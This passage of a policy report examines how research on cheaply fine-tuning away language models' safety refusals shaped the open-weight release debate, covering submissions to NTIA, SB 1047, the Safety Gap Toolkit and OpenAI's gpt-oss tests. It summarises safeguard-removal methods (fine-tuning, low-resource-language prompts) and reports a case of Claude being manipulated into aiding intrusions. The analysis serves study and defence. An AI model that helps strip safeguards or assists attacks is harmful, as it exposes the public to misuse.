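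They still want a mix of open and closed models, and they say it is unclear how much "counterfactual risk", also called marginal risk, open models add. The 2024 brief had advised policymakers to look beyond the distinction between open and closed. In the newer paper, they allow that the right choice may differ by model. Some models might enable serious misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, others might concentrate too much power if kept closed, and a few might be dangerous either way.

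One of their practical suggestions is staged release, in which a developer gives limited access first, watches for misuse and publishes the weights later. The developer can monitor use while the model is still closed, before a release that nobody can reverse. Staged release does not seem to be common. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and found no mention of it or of training for tamper resistance, though developers may do such things without reporting them. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and one, for gpt-oss, covered tests against tampering.

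In the 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues argue that good safeguards would help open models avoid a backlash. Henderson and Qi had raised a similar concern in the durability paper, where they warned of bans. Casper and colleagues also report that some major open-weight developers still do not consistently offer legal protection to researchers who test their models in good faith. Henderson and Qi had asked for this protection in their brief two years earlier.

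### Qi's own view

All of these texts are jointly authored, so they show what Qi was willing to sign but not which arguments were his. There is no known statement by Qi alone about releasing weights. On the homepage he kept as a doctoral student, he described his aims as understanding the vulnerabilities of machine learning systems and finding ways to counter them, and did not discuss release.

MATS lists Qi as an OpenAI employee, but he signed the brief and both 2024 papers while at Princeton, so they are not statements of OpenAI's position. OpenAI's decisions about its own weights are also not evidence of what Qi thinks. However, OpenAI had already supported his research with research credits for the 2023 study, which exposed a weakness in OpenAI's own product, and a grant for his work on the durability paper.

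## How have critics and supporters of open release used the findings?

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how the government should treat powerful open-weight models. Two of the replies, both dated 27 March, cited Qi's 2023 fine-tuning paper but drew opposite conclusions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which works on catastrophic risks from AI, used it to argue that developers lose control of a model when they release the weights. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, used it to argue that closed models have the same weakness. Others made similar arguments from parallel studies, or without citing any research.

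### The case for withholding the strongest models

MIRI argues that anyone who has a model's weights can strip out its refusal training for very little money. As evidence, it links to Qi's paper and two parallel studies from the same autumn, *Shadow Alignment* and *BadLlama*. MIRI also makes the familiar points that nobody can monitor a model on a private machine or take back the weights once they are released.

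MIRI thought the models of 2024 were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it saw the benefits to outside researchers as a reason to make those models more open. It wanted to set a precedent for stronger models. Under its proposal, developers could release weights if an evaluator, using every feasible enhancement, failed to get meaningful help with dangerous tasks. MIRI admits that someone may discover a better enhancement after the release.

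The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) relies on a parallel study, in which Anjali Gopal and colleagues spent about $200 on computing to remove Llama-2-70B's safeguards on virology. It also cites Evo, a model that designs DNA and proteins. As a precaution, Evo's developers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from the training data. Less than a month after the model's release, someone fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, but the episode shows that outsiders with the right data can put back what a developer leaves out. The Center suggested that the government consider narrow export controls on future models with dangerous biological abilities.

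Other critics argue similarly without citing fine-tuning studies in their summaries or published excerpts. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommends keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, adds that Chinese laboratories could download models that US chip export controls would make it hard for them to train. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) offer a milder option in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, listing staged release and structured access (giving selected users limited access) among the controls a developer should use where appropriate.

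FAR.AI's argument also applies to closed models. In *Illusory Safety*, the group urges developers to judge any model that outsiders can fine-tune by the most harmful version an attacker could make, and to assume in risk assessments that the model will help with any request as well as it can. *Illusory Safety* mentions earlier fine-tuning research but doesn't name the researchers.

Its researchers then tried to measure how much difference this assumption makes. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, cite Qi directly, both for the fragility of refusals and for the weakness of supposedly durable safeguards. They estimated a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as

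accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge × share of dangerous requests it complies with

and compared the result before and after removing the safeguards. Llama 3 models usually complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests before and up to 95% after. Accuracy on the biology test barely changed, but it rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. If compliance goes from 5% to 95% in both, the small model's score rises by 0.50 and the large model's by 0.77. Dombrowski and colleagues call this difference the safety gap, and it also widened with size in the Qwen 2.5 family.

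This is the best evidence for the critics' claim that the danger of removing safeguards grows with capability. But the knowledge test, WMDP, is only a proxy, and a model that does well on it may still give poor help with a real weapon. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although another removal method left it almost unchanged. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* doesn't compare these models with closed models or a search engine, so it doesn't measure marginal risk.

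Its practical recommendation, to test models with their safeguards removed, is easier to defend, because tests with the safeguards intact reveal little about what an attacker could do with the weights. As of mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their models with the safeguards removed.

### SB 1047 and liability

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, nearly wrote into law the view that a developer can be negligent if its model is too easy to fine-tune for harm. The final bill covered models that used very large amounts of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

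That duty extended to versions fine-tuned by other people, unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Removing refusals costs far less, so the original developer would still have owed that duty for almost any copy with its refusals removed. The bill did not cite Qi, but his results show why this provision mattered so much to developers of open models.

In March 2024, researchers at Stanford HAI and elsewhere warned NTIA that liability for downstream use could "chill the open foundation model ecosystem", because open developers cannot easily control that risk (Stanford HAI, 2024). They did not cite Qi's work, though his co-author Peter Henderson was one of the 21 signatories. Both sides of the liability dispute accepted that developers lose control after release, which one side saw as a reason for more care beforehand and the other as a reason not to hold developers responsible.

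The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it targeted the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not include SB 1047's duty of care for modified copies.

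### The case against singling out weights

CDT makes the most direct use of Qi's finding that fine-tuning broke the safeguards of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Because of this finding, it questions whether fragile safeguards are a "key differentiating concern between open and closed foundation models". It also cites a similar study by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues, who used 340 examples to undermine GPT-4's safeguards with a 95% success rate. In another study, researchers bypassed GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time without fine-tuning, by translating requests into languages with little training data.

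CDT also lists real incidents involving closed systems, including fake sexual images of Taylor Swift and robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. But the company responses it describes weaken the parity argument. Microsoft tightened its image filters, and ElevenLabs, the voice company, blocked the user responsible. CDT concedes that the publisher of an open model cannot reliably do either, and calls this difference "clearly relevant". Qi's result supports CDT's claim about refusal training, but refusal training is only one of a host's defences.

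CDT also uses the same paper to argue that research on fragile safeguards depended on open models and "would not have been possible otherwise". The claim goes too far for the 2023 study, since the GPT-3.5 experiments needed only a fine-tuning API. It better describes Qi's later work, which compared models token by token and attacked defences built into the weights.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar had made a different argument in their 2023 essay *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They mention "recent research" on fine-tuning closed models without naming it in the text. They argue that refusal training made chatbots fit for ordinary users and still deters casual misuse, because most people use finished products rather than installing and modifying a model. But they say it was never a plausible defence against determined attackers, since a government can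 train its own model, and a scammer or terrorist group with a small budget can pay someone to fine-tune an open one. They add that even a worldwide ban on new open models would leave the old ones in circulation, and that these are already good enough for scams and disinformation.

They conclude that society should defend the likely targets, such as social media platforms and software codebases. This is a good reply to people who treat broken refusals as an emergency in themselves. It is less convincing for future models, because an old model that can write a scam email may not be able to do what a much stronger one can. Qi's experiments with ordinary data also complicate the essay's more reassuring half, because a company can accidentally weaken its model's refusals and leave its customers with less of the protection they provide.

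All three essayists also signed the Stanford comment, which proposes a test for when weights matter. Under this test, anyone claiming that open models are dangerous should specify the threat, existing attacks and defences, evidence of marginal risk, how well society could adapt, and the assumptions involved. The signatories had applied the test to studies of seven kinds of misuse and found persuasive evidence of marginal risk for only one, child sexual abuse material. Their own preliminary assessment also found considerable marginal risk from non-consensual intimate images, but little from automated discovery of software vulnerabilities.

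So the marginal-risk test does not always favour release. Even where the Stanford group found a problem, it thought the best place to intervene might be downstream of the weights. CDT made a similar argument about biological weapons. It cited studies by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND in which access to a language model gave no statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. CDT argued that materials and laboratory work were the main obstacles for an attacker, and favoured measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

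The Johns Hopkins researchers accepted those results but thought they were a poor guide to the future. The studies were small, used models that would soon be out of date and did not test models trained specifically on virology. Laboratory automation might also lower the practical barriers that CDT was counting on.

### How NTIA weighed the two cases

In a footnote to the *Public Safety* chapter of its July 2024 report, NTIA cites the Stanford article about Qi's 2023 paper, but only in connection with filters that block attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It cites *BadLlama* for the removal of safeguards from open models and the study by Zhan and colleagues for the fine-tuning of closed ones.

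NTIA responds to the parity argument that hosts have further defences. They can screen the data that customers send and add safety examples during fine-tuning. Relying on a policy report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, NTIA says that neither measure works reliably once people have the weights. Qi's own experiments with safety examples would have been useful evidence that such defences help a host.

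The agency nevertheless adopted the supporters' test. NTIA's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for a risk to count as marginal:

- It must be greater with open weights than with closed models.
- It must be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
- It must come from future releases, over and above what models already in circulation make possible.

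NTIA also warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one, a point some supporters of open release leave out. Risks from both open and closed models need managing, perhaps in different ways.

NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, helped with weapons more than information already on the internet did. Its *Recommendations* therefore favour monitoring over restriction, but keep the option to restrict future models. Officials would set thresholds for particular risks and act when the evidence crossed them. They would watch the strongest closed models for early warning, because open models tend to reach the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway".

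Restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open model, but NTIA acknowledged that, under its plan, the evidence to justify them might arrive only after release. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025, six months after publication.

### Where the disagreement stands now

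The parity claim has become weaker for the newest models. The closed models that FAR.AI fine-tuned in early 2025 all scored above 80% for harmfulness, but FAR.AI noted that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped its attacks on them. Prompt-based attacks still work on models without a fine-tuning service, but in most cases they removed refusals less completely than fine-tuning did. OpenAI decided in 2026 to wind down self-serve fine-tuning, which removes part of the original comparison.

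Closed models can also be misused. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude into helping with attempted intrusions at about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. Supporters of open release can cite this as a failure of a closed model's safeguards against a capable attacker, while critics can reply that Anthropic was able to detect the activity and ban the accounts because it hosted the model.

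NTIA's 2024 finding on capability no longer describes the strongest models. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had shown that its model would enable an attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that their models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Those safeguards include filters and monitoring that developers could not keep in place after releasing the weights.

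Open models' lag behind closed ones has also proved short. In March 2024 MIRI estimated it at about two years, while Withers expected rising costs and secrecy to lengthen it. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and reported results comparable to those of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which OpenAI had previewed about four months earlier. A capability that worries the developer of a closed model may therefore appear in a downloadable model within months.

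OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss in August 2025 are the clearest attempt so far to satisfy both sides. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe fine-tuning the larger gpt-oss model to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Critics had asked for this kind of test because it doesn't count a model's refusals as a safeguard. The researchers then compared the fine-tuned model with other models, as the marginal-risk test requires. It performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

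OpenAI treated these results as support for releasing the model. Comparing it with other open models is more useful for judging marginal risk than comparing it with o3, because attackers could not download o3. The proper baseline for o3 is what attackers could get out of it despite OpenAI's defences, which may be less than its full capability. OpenAI also wanted to release the model it was testing, and the tests cannot rule out better fine-tuning methods later. Still, they show that a developer can test for the removal of safeguards before release, and the same procedure could justify withholding a stronger model.

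Evidence on whether society can defend the targets is scarcer and mixed. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software used by DNA suppliers had missed many toxins redesigned with AI. After a software update, the tools caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. This supports the argument for downstream defence, because suppliers can improve their screening without controlling any model's weights. But the tools still missed some designs, and they help only where suppliers use them. US law did not then require every supplier to screen orders.

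US policy has moved towards the supporters' position. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models and leaves the decision to release them to developers, but also calls for federal evaluation of national security risks and better DNA screening. The European Union exempts many open models from some of its transparency rules, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce those risks, whether the weights are open or closed.

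Developers that release weights may still withhold some of their work. Meta (2024) told NTIA that it had sometimes withheld tools because it thought the risks were too high, and in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". OpenAI released gpt-oss while keeping its strongest models closed. This selective approach is close in principle to what MIRI asked for, but the developers choose the tests and decide what counts as too dangerous.
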